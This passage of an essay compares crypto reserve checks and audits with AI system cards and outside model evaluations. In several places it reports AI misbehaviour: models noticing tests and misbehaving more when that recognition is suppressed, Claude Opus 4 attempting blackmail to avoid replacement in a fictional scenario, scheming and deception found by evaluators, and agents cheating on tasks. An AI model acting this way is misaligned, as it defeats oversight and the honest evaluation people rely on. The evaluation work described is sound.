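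The surplus has changed considerably since the audited date. Sandmark reports that it was $8.2 billion at the end of March 2026 and $4.11 billion at the end of June, against liabilities of about $184 billion. It had recovered to $7.95 billion by September 30, according to Radar Digital's *Tether* (2026), which then estimated that falls in gold and bitcoin prices could have reduced it to $3.29 billion by late November. The November figure is hypothetical because it assumes Tether neither traded nor earned anything in the meantime. A surplus of about 2% of liabilities, held partly in volatile assets, can change a lot between reports. Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, has said the company will have annual audits and keep the quarterly attestations, according to COIN360 (2026).

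### How proof of reserves works

Anyone can count a stablecoin issuer's tokens on the blockchain, but an exchange is harder to check because it records its debts to customers in a private database. In the weeks after FTX failed, nearly every major exchange rushed to adopt proof of reserves, according to The Block's *Proof of Reserves*. This method is meant to compare what an exchange owes with what it holds, without publishing customers' balances under their names.

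The usual method for the first half is a Merkle sum tree. It relies on hashes, short strings of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of data and that change completely if the data change. Take an exchange with four customers, who hold 20 tokens between them:

```
                Root: 20
              /          \
        Left: 8          Right: 12
        /     \          /       \
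    Ana: 5  Ben: 3  Chloe: 10  Dev: 2
```

1. The exchange gives each customer an entry made up of a balance and a hash of the account's details.
2. It joins the entries in pairs. Each pair gets the sum of the two balances and a new hash calculated from both entries.
3. It repeats this until one entry is left, the root, and publishes it. The root states that the exchange owes 20 tokens.
4. To check her balance, Chloe receives Dev's entry, without his name, and the entry for the left-hand pair. She adds 10 and 2 to get 12, then 12 and 8 to get 20, and calculates the hashes along the way. If her result matches the published root, the total includes her 10 tokens.
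5. The exchange shows that it controls wallets holding at least 20 tokens, for example by signing a message with their secret keys.

The method takes little work for customers, since each needs only about 20 entries to reach the root even with a million accounts. Publishing a single root for everyone also prevents the exchange from showing different roots to different customers.

An exchange can still cheat by leaving customers out of the tree. Suppose it owes 20 tokens but has only 18. It could build the tree without Dev, and the other three customers' checks would all succeed. Only Dev could discover the omission, by running his own check. If each customer has a 1% chance of checking, an exchange that drops 100 accounts at random has a 63% chance of at least one of them noticing. With 500 accounts, the chance is above 99%. A dishonest exchange would instead drop accounts whose owners had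 not logged in for years, since they are unlikely to check.

The exchange could also add an invented customer with a negative balance. An entry of minus 8 would lower the total from 20 to 12 without changing any real balance. This is close to what happened at FTX, where the software let Alameda's balance go far below zero. Some exchanges now add a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that can show that no balance in the tree is negative and that the sum is right, without revealing the balances themselves.

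The cryptography cannot reveal a debt that is not in the tree. If an exchange owes a bank $500 million, the bank has no entry to check because it is not a customer. The wallet half of the proof has the same limits as any attestation, because the exchange could have borrowed the tokens the night before and could send them elsewhere an hour later.

### Mazars' withdrawal and the PCAOB warning

Binance, the largest crypto exchange, was among the first to promise proof of reserves after FTX collapsed. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, presented it as a way to restore trust in the industry (Schwartz, 2022, *Binance says ‘proof of reserves’ can restore trust in the crypto industry*). Binance hired the South African affiliate of the accounting firm Mazars to prepare a report. Blockworks reported that industry insiders and other critics objected that the report's figures did not do enough to show whether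 Binance was solvent.

Mazars's report on Binance covered only bitcoin and was an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, in which the client decides what the accountant will check and the accountant reports the results without giving an opinion. In December 2022, Mazars suspended this work for all its crypto clients, citing concerns about how the public understood the reports. The withdrawal was not a finding against Binance, but customers lost the backing of the accounting firm's name, which had given the report credibility.

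The following March, staff at the PCAOB's investor office officially raised the same concern. PCAOB's *Investor Advisory* (2023) warned that proof-of-reserves engagements are not audits and "do not provide any meaningful assurance to investors or the public". The staff listed the gaps that appear in the four-customer example: other liabilities, borrowed assets, and anything that happens after the date of the check. They added that the reports do not cover a company's internal controls and follow no uniform standard, and that management may withhold a report if it dislikes the result.

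"No meaningful assurance" is a little strong for the cryptographic version. A customer who checks the tree learns that the exchange has acknowledged the right balance, which no FTX customer could have learned. But the warning seems right about whether an exchange can pay all its debts.

Exchanges have kept publishing reserve reports anyway. Bybit (2025) announced its 27th in November 2025, checked by the security company Hacken, nine months after hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit. MEXC (2026) was still issuing reports in October 2026, and Binance publishes one each month. Binance has also tightened its method. For years, until January 2026, it compared the holdings in its wallets with customers' balances alone. Binance said that leaving out its own balances had inflated the ratio, according to TradeInformer's *Binance updates Proof of Reserves policy in “commitment to transparency”*.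 If customers have 100 tokens on an exchange, the exchange has 10 of its own there, and the wallets hold 110, the old method gives 110% and the new one 100%.

### Binance before and after the theft

Hackers broke into Binance on October 29, 2026. The company put the total impact at about $6.3 billion, but roughly $3 billion of that was in assets frozen on blockchains, so the final loss may be smaller, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Puts Breach Impact at $6.3 Billion, Including Frozen Assets* (2026).

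At the end of 2025, before the theft, Binance's reserve reports covered about $163 billion of customers' assets in 45 tokens, according to COIN360. The last snapshot before the theft showed customers holding about 32 billion USDT, calculated from the 7.95% fall to 29.48 billion reported in Whale Alert's *Binance proof-of-reserves shows USDT holdings down 7.95%* (2026). But the reports showed balances at one moment and were not full financial statements, as MEXC's *Binance details 39th Proof of Reserves, Feb. 1 snapshot* (2026) also described. They did not cover how well Binance guarded its keys and systems, the weakness that mattered on October 29.

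They also gave customers little idea of how large a loss Binance could absorb. Anyone can view the company's emergency fund on the blockchain, but it holds only about $1 billion when full, less than a sixth of the amount at issue. The rest had to come from a futures insurance fund and the company's own treasury.

Two days after the theft, Binance (2026) said it had used those sources to cover about 90% of the affected assets, and took a new snapshot. The snapshot covered ten tokens and showed all of them as fully backed. The missing 10% was in less widely traded tokens outside those ten. Binance disclosed this gap in the same announcement, but a customer who looked only at the snapshot would have seen full coverage. The zero-knowledge proof needed 40 to 50 hours of computing, and Binance reported that it was complete on November 2, according to NewsBTC's *Binance Publishes New Proof-of-Reserves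 Snapshot Following October Attack* (2026).

Withdrawals provided better evidence here. Binance reopened them, and customers took out billions of dollars more than they put in. A company that had only borrowed tokens for a snapshot of its reserves would have struggled to pay them. Binance had promised to bear the loss itself, although this was very expensive at the time, and by early November it appeared to be keeping that promise.

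### System cards as single-date checks

When an AI developer releases a major new model, it usually publishes a system card, sometimes called a model card, which describes how it tested the model and what it found. For the most capable models, the card reports results of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and sometimes results from third-party evaluators who had access to the model before release.

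The developer makes most of the choices that Tether made in September 2017. It decides when testing starts, how long it lasts, which version of the model the testers get, what they try, and usually how much is published. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days, and that testers often worked on earlier versions of a model than the one it released. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing faster and that the versions were "basically identical". That may well be true, but outsiders could not compare the versions.

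A company can also prepare a special version of a model for testing. The same month, Meta entered its new Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers. The entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and Meta released a different version to developers. Although the ranking measured popularity rather than safety, the case resembles the transfer from Bitfinex because the result was real but did not describe what customers would get.

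A model can become more capable after it is tested, because the developer may add web access or let it run code, and users find ways of prompting it that the testers didn't try. Several safety frameworks also make no provision for drawing out a model's full abilities, so some results may be too low even at the time of testing.

Tether's shortfall was easy to find because it existed on most days, but dangerous behavior in a model may be very rare. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, there is only about a 10% chance that the behavior will appear in 1,000 independent test conversations. At 10 million conversations a day, it will happen about 1,000 times daily. Testers can improve their odds by focusing on situations where harmful behavior is likely, but the result then depends on how well they guess which situations those are.

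More tests do not help much if the model behaves differently in them. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had found this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and when researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that recognition, it misbehaved somewhat more often. Tether's managers knew the date of their review, but an AI model could recognize a test even if the developer ran it honestly and without warning its staff. The closest equivalent to a review on a random date would be to examine a sample of the model's real conversations, which raises privacy problems and can only happen after people have started using the model.

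Publication has been uneven as well. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Outside experts criticized the card for its lack of detail on safety. Google said the first release had been "experimental". In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. All three companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and Google and OpenAI had told the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. Companies could decide when the promise applied by calling a release "experimental" or saying a model was not "frontier". These cases all came before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

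The better system cards deserve more credit than the better reserve reports. Some are well over a hundred pages long and include unflattering results. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 reported that, in a fictional scenario, the model had tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Tether did not volunteer anything comparable about its accounts.

### Reserves can be counted and safety has to be judged

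Safety tests differ from reserve attestations in what the checker measures. Once people agree on what counts as a reserve, checking Tether's reserves on a given day is arithmetic. Tether's dispute with the CFTC was largely about that definition, specifically whether money at Bitfinex should count. But two competent accountants with the same definition and the same bank statements should reach the same number.

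Two competent teams testing the same model may reach different conclusions. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model would give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. Nobody can run the real experiment, so the testers might instead have volunteers plan a harmless laboratory task, or ask experts to grade the model's answers. They then have to decide how well those results carry over to weapons work and how much help is "meaningful". A developer under pressure to release can favor the convenient answer at each step without stating anything false.

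Reserve counts and safety tests also differ in what they can prove. A proper count that finds $443 million proves that the money was there that evening. A test in which a model fails to write a working cyberattack shows only that these testers, with these methods, did not get it to write one. Success is much stronger evidence that a model can do something than failure is that it can't, so a system card that reports no dangerous capabilities is always weaker evidence of safety than a proper count is of reserves.

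AI models are easier to check than reserves in two respects. A model's weights stay the same until the developer changes them, whereas $382 million can leave a bank account overnight. An evaluator who records exactly which version it tested can test that version again a year later, if the developer has kept it and allows access. Outsiders can also repeat many of the tests once a model is on sale, and researchers regularly find ways around a new model's safeguards within days of its release. Nobody outside Tether could have repeated Friedman's count the next morning. Outsiders are similarly limited when a developer uses a model only in-house, because they depend entirely on the tests the developer allows.

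## Audits, and who chooses and pays the auditor

Two American accounting firms audited FTX and approved its accounts, although Alameda was using customers' money throughout the years they examined. Full-year audits like these should find the kind of shortfall that Tether's one-day review missed.

### FTX's two auditors

Separate companies ran FTX's two exchanges, and each company had its own auditor. Armanino audited FTX US, which served American customers, and approved its accounts for 2020 and 2021. Prager Metis audited FTX Trading, which ran the international exchange. Six days after the bankruptcy filing, FTX's new managers had found no audited accounts for Alameda.

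Going Concern's *If There Was a PCAOB In the Metaverse* quotes the writer Francine McKenna, who called the use of two audit firms for Bankman-Fried's companies the first red flag for anyone reading the reports. Companies with a common owner can have different auditors for ordinary reasons, but here neither firm was responsible for tracking money across all of the companies.

Most of what outsiders know about the Prager Metis audits comes from a complaint by the US securities regulator, the SEC (2024). The firm settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has decided whether they are true.

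According to the complaint, FTX had already failed to find a willing auditor when Bankman-Fried met a Prager Metis partner in late January 2021. He wanted audited accounts to raise money from investors and prepare for a stock market listing. Prager Metis began work on February 8, before it had decided whether to accept FTX as a client. Several partners objected that the firm was in its busiest season and had too little experience with crypto exchanges. One warned that FTX's records seemed to omit billions of dollars in assets and significant dealings between related companies. The partner leading the audit conceded that staffing would be "somewhat on the fly" and went ahead. He later said he had thought customers' cash went "into the blockchain" rather than into a bank account.

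FTX gave the auditors at Prager Metis documents showing that customers wired their dollars to Alameda's bank accounts. The auditors planned no work on the obvious next questions, whether Alameda kept that money apart from its own and whether the balances matched FTX's ledger. FTX also told the auditors that it lent money to Alameda. They recorded this in a one-line note and accepted that Alameda borrowed on the same terms as any small customer, so they never examined its almost unlimited credit.

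The first audit report, dated July 30, 2021, covered 2020 and part of 2019. The second, dated April 2, 2022, covered 2021, when the amount Alameda owed FTX rose from zero to $1.2 billion, about 44% of FTX's total assets. The debt included two transfers of $400 million each to an account that Alameda used to misappropriate customers' money. The auditors did no meaningful work to find out what the transfers were for. They relied on FTX's statement that the two companies had a "treasury management agreement" and on a one-page confirmation of the balance, which Bankman-Fried signed for Alameda on April 2, the day FTX issued the accounts.

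Auditors often ask a debtor to confirm a debt, but the answer is useful only if the debtor is independent of the company. Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX and the debtor. FTX also left customers' cash and tokens off its balance sheet. That can be correct for a firm that only looks after other people's property, but the auditors had not checked whether this was true of FTX.

In September 2024, the SEC (2024) announced that Prager Metis would pay $745,000 over the FTX audits, hire a consultant to review its procedures and accept restrictions on taking new audit clients. The SEC accused the firm of negligence but not of helping with the fraud. The SEC's *In the Matter of Francis Decker, CPA* (2026) found that the lead partner had engaged in improper professional conduct. He settled without admitting or denying the findings. He can no longer practice before the SEC as an accountant but may ask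 for reinstatement after two years, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Settles with Audit Partner for Failures Related to FTX Audit* (2026).

Prager Metis's lawyer called the firm "a victim of the collusive fraud by management at FTX" in a statement quoted in Accounting Today's *Prager Metis to pay $1.95M for FTX audits, independence violations*. FTX's managers did lie, and an ordinary audit might well have missed a hidden setting in the exchange's software. But the auditors already had the documents showing that customers' money went to Alameda, and they could see a related company's debt growing to $1.2 billion, so they could have asked about both despite the managers' lies.

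Armanino's chief operating officer gave a different defense, saying that the firm was "never engaged to audit internal controls" and that the standards for private companies do not require this, according to Business Insider's *FTX US's auditor stands by its accounting work* (2022). Internal controls are the procedures that stop staff from misusing or misrecording money. FTX's were extremely poor. Managers approved invoices over the messaging app Slack, for example. The defense seems to describe the rules correctly, but it also means that a customer who read that FTX's accounts were audited would have learned little about the procedures protecting deposits.

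### Indemnity clauses

The SEC brought a separate case against Prager Metis over contracts in which clients agreed to indemnify the firm, or cover its legal liability. Someone who relies on a careless audit can often sue the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be careful. An indemnity weakens that reason because the client would pay instead. The SEC has treated such clauses as incompatible with independence since at least 1982.

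The clauses covered 62 audits, 11 examinations and 144 reviews between December 2017 and October 2020, according to Ho, in *Securities Regulator Charges Accounting Firm Prager Metis with Widespread Auditor Violations*. A new partner warned senior colleagues about them in January 2019, but the firm then signed 51 more contracts containing them. Prager Metis replied that the clauses were old template language it had never tried to enforce, and that the SEC did not allege any effect on the quality of its work. The firm and its California affiliate eventually paid $1.205 million, after earning more than $3 million in fees from the clients concerned.

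According to Ho, the SEC alleged that Prager Metis issued reports in which it claimed to be independent, and that many clients included them in their own SEC filings. The case shows how little a client may know about its auditor's independence. It does not explain the FTX audits, because the period it covers ended four months before FTX hired the firm.

### Wirecard's bank confirmations

EY, one of the Big Four accounting networks, audited Wirecard for about a decade, so an inexperienced auditor cannot explain what happened there. Wirecard claimed that trustees were holding €1.9 billion for it in bank accounts in Asia, first in Singapore and later in the Philippines.

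The standard way to check a bank balance is to write to the bank for a direct reply. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that EY had failed to do this with the Singapore bank for three years, relying instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard itself. When EY checked with the two Philippine banks in 2020, they said the documents were false and Wirecard was not their customer. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and the company collapsed within days. Germany's private accounting panel had not found the gap in the accounts either.

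EY described the scheme as an elaborate fraud by several parties around the world, designed to deceive investors and auditors. Forged documents are harder to deal with than anything Prager Metis faced, but auditors get confirmations directly from banks because a client might forge them. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest firms.

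Wirecard chose and paid EY, as FTX chose and paid Prager Metis. But Wirecard also shows that auditors do not always protect the company that pays them. In 2019, after press reports of fraud, its supervisory board hired KPMG for a special investigation, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify that the money existed. KPMG probably had less to lose from a damaging report, because it had been hired for one investigation and had no earlier opinions on these accounts to defend.

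### Audits of code

Another kind of audit in crypto examines code rather than accounts. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds funds and pays them out according to rules in its code. Anyone who finds a mistake in the code may be able to take the money, often within minutes, and no bank can reverse the payment. Many projects therefore hire a security company to examine the code before launch. Reviewers read the program, run automated tools on it and give the project a list of flaws ranked by severity. The project fixes the ones it considers important and usually publishes the report.

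The crypto industry calls an outside review of a project's code an audit, although no professional body licenses the reviewers or sets binding rules for their work. The project chooses and pays the reviewer, decides which parts of the code to include, and can change the code afterwards.

Even a diligent project can miss a serious flaw. Balancer, a decentralized exchange that runs on smart contracts, had published 11 audits of one version of its system, by four security companies, when an attacker took more than $100 million from that version's token pools on November 3, 2025. The flaw was in how the code rounded numbers. Rounding barely affects large balances, but rounding 8.9 down to 8 loses a tenth of the value. The attacker reduced the balances in a pool to a few tiny units, made a long series of trades that turned the rounding errors into a false price, and bought tokens at that price.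 Trail of Bits, one of the four companies, wrote afterwards that it had noticed a rounding problem in related code in 2021 but could not determine how serious it was.

Statistics on audited projects look more favorable than this case. The security company Halborn studied the 100 largest hacks of decentralized finance projects through 2024. About 20% of the hacked projects had been audited, and they accounted for about 11% of the money lost. Halborn sells audits, so it has an interest in the result. A larger problem is that the figures cover only hacked projects, so they don't show how much of the sector's money was in audited projects. If that share was 80%, audited projects lost about one thirty-second as much per dollar as the others, but if it was 11%, they lost just as much. Even the lower loss rate would not prove that the audits helped, because careful teams are more likely to pay for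 one.

Many large thefts also don't involve the code that reviewers examine. The hackers who stole $1.5 billion from Bybit in 2025 tampered with the web page that staff used to approve transfers, so the staff unknowingly approved the theft.

### The Gujarat experiment

None of these cases can show what the same auditors would have reported if someone else had chosen and paid them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat had required its heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit each year. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and smoke, and sent the results to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

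Each plant hired its own auditor. Under the system's safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and doing the work properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

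The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists and the regulator put a random half of them under a new system, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
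4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat checks, half of the total, earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also ran repeat checks at some plants under the old system. They could then compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the chimney. The clearest sign of false reporting was a pile of results just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, these are the shares of readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit:

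| | Auditors' readings | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the particle limit, while the repeat checks showed that 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%.

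Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The difference between the systems was therefore not simply due to honest auditors moving to the better-paid jobs.

The plants changed their behavior too. About six months after the last audit visits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that average levels were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the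 year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. Without the threat of such penalties, more accurate reports might have had no effect on pollution.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus probably helped, because reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, but that comparison was not randomized. Random assignment might do little without repeat checks, since a plant could still bribe the auditor assigned to it. Some false reporting also continued after the reform, as the 39% in the table suggests. The results still convinced Gujarat's regulator, which issued guidelines requiring random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

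This study is uncomfortable for crypto because Gujarat's old rules looked good. They already included certificates, rotation and the threat of disqualification, which are the usual remedies after an audit scandal, but the auditor's income still depended on the plant's goodwill.

### Who lets the evaluators in

AI developers choose their outside reviewers much as Gujarat's plants once did. No general law gives an evaluator the right to test an unreleased model, so access depends on the developer. Who pays varies more. METR, the nonprofit that first proposed safety frameworks, has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted computing credits and free use of their models. Taxpayers fund government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Security companies that test models usually charge the developer, as an accounting firm would.

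An evaluator that takes no fee from the developer is under less pressure, but it could still lose access to the next model if it publishes a harsh report. For an organization that exists to test the newest models, that may be worse than losing a customer. There is no good public evidence that a developer has punished an evaluator this way, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it because a developer can stop inviting an evaluator without giving a reason.

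Developers can also control what evaluators publish. When METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR added that this was not true of its other published reports. Government institutes often share their findings with the developer privately, and the public then sees only a summary in the system card. Some secrecy is justified, since a full report on how a model helped with a biological weapon could be dangerous. But a developer's lawyers should not decide what to withhold, because they also have to protect the company.

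METR's conclusions about GPT-5 depended partly on what OpenAI told it. METR had asked OpenAI to confirm a list of statements about how the company had trained the model, which METR could not check for itself. Prager Metis also relied on its client's word, but METR told readers which statements it was relying on and how its conclusions would weaken if they were untrue. Readers of FTX's accounts had no way of knowing that Prager Metis had relied on Bankman-Fried's signature as evidence for 44% of the assets.

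Some evaluators have been willing to disappoint a developer. In 2025, Apollo Research, a British organization that tests whether models deceive their users or developers, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic published the advice in its system card, said it had since largely fixed the problem, and released a later version. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested that a short evaluation would have revealed little. Accountants can similarly issue a disclaimer of opinion when they cannot get enough evidence, which would have been the right response to FTX's accounts.

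The two Claude cases reflect well on Apollo, and on Anthropic for publishing the results. They also show the limits of the arrangement, since Anthropic could release both models regardless of Apollo's findings and it alone decided whether the fix was good enough.

A typical outside review tests a single model for a few kinds of dangerous behavior over several days or weeks. It does not examine whether thieves could copy the model's weights, how the company uses the model in-house, or whether managers followed their own safety framework. As with the missing work on Alameda, a reader may assume someone has checked these things. METR went further in October 2026 and reported gaps in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents.

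### Four levels of assurance

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants to make such differences visible. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the nonprofit in January 2026, and it does not plan to conduct audits itself. Its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and must take a good deal on trust, which is roughly what the best outside reviews do today. Higher levels require more access to the company's staff and internal records, and more independent checking of what the company says. At level 4, auditors would verify a developer's claims continuously, with methods designed to work even if the company tried to deceive them. Countries could rely on that level to enforce a treaty.

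A scale like this would have been useful in crypto, where companies used "audit" for everything from a lawyer's check of two bank balances to a year's examination by KPMG, which finally audited Tether. If a developer had to state that its model had a level 1 review, readers would know not to treat it as a full inspection.

The levels mainly describe how deep a review goes. FTX's auditors had the important documents but did not understand them, and auditors in Gujarat could measure whatever they liked but had reasons not to, so depth was not the main problem in either case. An auditor who has deep access but depends on the developer for next year's contract could produce a more detailed report that is no more honest. The choice of auditor will matter more from 2028, when Illinois begins to require annual independent audits of large developers.

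Central payment looks like the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to apply to AI. Developers could pay a levy into a fund that hires the evaluators. This would cost developers about the same as hiring evaluators directly, and no evaluator would lose income for displeasing a developer.

Random assignment is harder to use for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified to take the same measurements. Only a few organizations can test a leading model for deception or for help with biological weapons, and they specialize. Random assignment could give a developer an evaluator that lacks the relevant expertise, as Prager Metis did at FTX. A public body could instead choose from a short list of qualified evaluators, which would at least take the choice away from the developer.

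A second team could check the first by rerunning a fifth of its tests on the same version of the model. But paying for agreement would be a mistake, because an accuracy bonus like Gujarat's would encourage both teams to use the most conventional test. It would be better to reward the second team for finding something the first one missed.

### Testing without the developer's commission

Some testers avoid the problem of access by waiting until a model is on sale. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from the company's own tests of AI agents. Developers cannot keep their scores out of it. One test uses 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat on tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan uses the same scenarios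 for every model, so readers can compare companies, which they can rarely do with the tests that each developer designs for its own system card.

But Gray Swan is not financially independent of the industry. It sells security testing and protection to companies that build and use AI, and leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have sponsored its public contests for breaking models' safeguards. These ties are not evidence that it favored anyone, and a tracker that made every customer look good would be worthless as advertising. Still, research on credit ratings suggests some caution. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. Gray Swan could help readers judge its results by listing what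 each developer on the tracker has paid it.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a different conflict of interest. It takes no fees from developers, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which wants American AI to win customers abroad. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download those models, so the center didn't need permission to test them. The best protection against bias is that others can repeat the tests on the same models.

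Outside testing also comes late. By the time Gray Swan can buy access to a model, the public has it too, and the developer may have been using it in-house for months. An outside tester can find that a released model is unsafe, but only a reviewer given earlier access, either by the company or by law, can warn the company before release.

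## Self-regulatory bodies with legal powers

An auditor or tester can report that a firm has broken a rule, but someone else has to make the firm stop. The Association for Digital Asset Markets (ADAM) had no legal powers, and FTX's executives sat on its board, so its failure is weak evidence about what a stronger body could do. Japan gave its crypto association legal standing in 2018, and FTX was among that association's members in 2022.

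### Japan's exchange association

The Tokyo exchange Mt. Gox went bankrupt in 2014, and from April 2017 Japanese law required crypto exchanges to register with the government and keep customers' assets separate from their own, according to the *Report by the Working Group on Crypto-asset Systems* (2025) from the Financial System Council, a government advisory body. When hackers robbed the exchange Coincheck in January 2018, it was trading under a transitional rule while the regulator considered its application. The industry had two rival associations, and neither had authority over all the exchanges.

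Within weeks of the theft, the 16 registered exchanges agreed to form a single body, now called the Japan Virtual and Crypto assets Exchange Association (JVCEA). In October 2018, the Financial Services Agency (FSA), Japan's financial regulator, accredited it under the law on payment services. The association could then write rules, inspect its members and discipline them, under FSA supervision. It also reviewed each token before a member could offer it to the public.

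Since 2020, the FSA has been able to refuse registration to an exchange that neither joins the association nor adopts equivalent rules. By contrast, an American exchange that disliked ADAM's code could stay out, and one that ADAM expelled could keep trading.

The association was inefficient despite its legal standing. The FSA gave it an "extremely stern warning" in two meetings in 2021, according to CoinDesk's summary of a *Financial Times* investigation that drew on minutes of the meetings. The FSA objected that anti-money-laundering rules were late and that it could not see how the association made decisions. It also found "poor management" and a lack of communication between the leadership and the roughly 40 member firms. The association's office staff formed a union to protect themselves, a very unusual step in Japan.

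Masao Yanaga, a member of the association's board, replied that it lacked resources and that the rules were hard to apply without international agreements on sharing data. The second point has some force, because the main rule at issue internationally, known as the Travel Rule, requires an exchange that sends tokens to tell the receiving exchange who the sender and recipient are. The rule works badly if exchanges abroad cannot handle that information. But Parliament did not wait for the association to solve this problem before writing the Travel Rule into law in 2022, and the law took effect in June 2023.

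The warning also shows an advantage of the Japanese system. The FSA had the authority to demand improvements from the association, while no one had that authority over ADAM.

### FTX's token

In February 2022, FTX's subsidiary FTX Japan began offering FTT, a token FTX had created. FTT gave holders discounts on trading fees, and its price depended largely on confidence in the exchange. Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, owned a great deal of FTT, so the price would probably collapse if Alameda had to sell.

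JVCEA seems to have recognized this danger. It approved FTT on the condition that FTX Japan monitor how much of the token Alameda held, according to Forkast's *Japan ruling party lawmaker calls for regulatory clarity after FTX debacle*, which draws on a Bloomberg interview with lawmaker Akihisa Shiozaki. But the association did not tell investors about the condition or the risk behind it. The size of Alameda's holdings became public in early November, and FTX was bankrupt within days.

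Nine months before the collapse, the association correctly identified the weakness that FTX's auditors never found, but its remedy was poor. It gave the monitoring to a subsidiary of FTX, whose founder also controlled Alameda, so the people most likely to hear bad news had the strongest reasons to keep quiet. A public notice that one related company owned much of the supply would have cost almost nothing and let investors judge for themselves.

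Shiozaki concluded that Japan needed more transparency about tokens' risks but should also relax its strict screening. At the time, JVCEA was planning to let exchanges list tokens more quickly if those tokens had already traded in Japan. The FTT case supports both conclusions, because a long private review had produced a useful warning that no investor could read.

### Why FTX Japan's customers got their money back

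FTX Japan reopened withdrawals at noon on February 21, 2023, a little over three months after FTX's bankruptcy. It was the first of the group's businesses to return customers' money, according to Bloomberg's *FTX Unit in Japan Becomes First to Resume Customer Withdrawals* (2023). Its customers could withdraw the tokens themselves, while most FTX customers elsewhere waited until at least 2025 and received cash based on their tokens' value in November 2022.

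The main reason was the law on asset segregation, which worked in several steps. This account follows *金融商品取引法及び資金決済に関する法律の一部を改正する法律案について*, an analysis by Kawai, Nagase and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Anderson Mori & Tomotsune.

1. The exchange had to hold customers' cash and tokens apart from its own, with the cash in trust.
2. It had to keep at least 95% of customers' tokens offline.
3. For any customer tokens it kept online, it had to set aside an equal number of its own tokens of the same kind.
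4. An outside accountant had to audit these arrangements regularly.
5. Customers had a claim on both pools of tokens ahead of the exchange's other creditors.

Suppose customers own 1,000 bitcoin. The exchange may keep up to 50 of them online, but must hold an equal number of its own in reserve. If it keeps 50 online and hackers take them all, 950 customer bitcoin and 50 reserve bitcoin remain, enough to repay everyone. If the exchange fails instead, its lenders cannot touch those coins until customers are repaid.

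FTX Japan was part of the American bankruptcy case, so its customers could easily have become general creditors. In December 2022, the company announced that the bankruptcy lawyers had confirmed that, under Japanese law, customers' assets should not be part of FTX Japan's estate.

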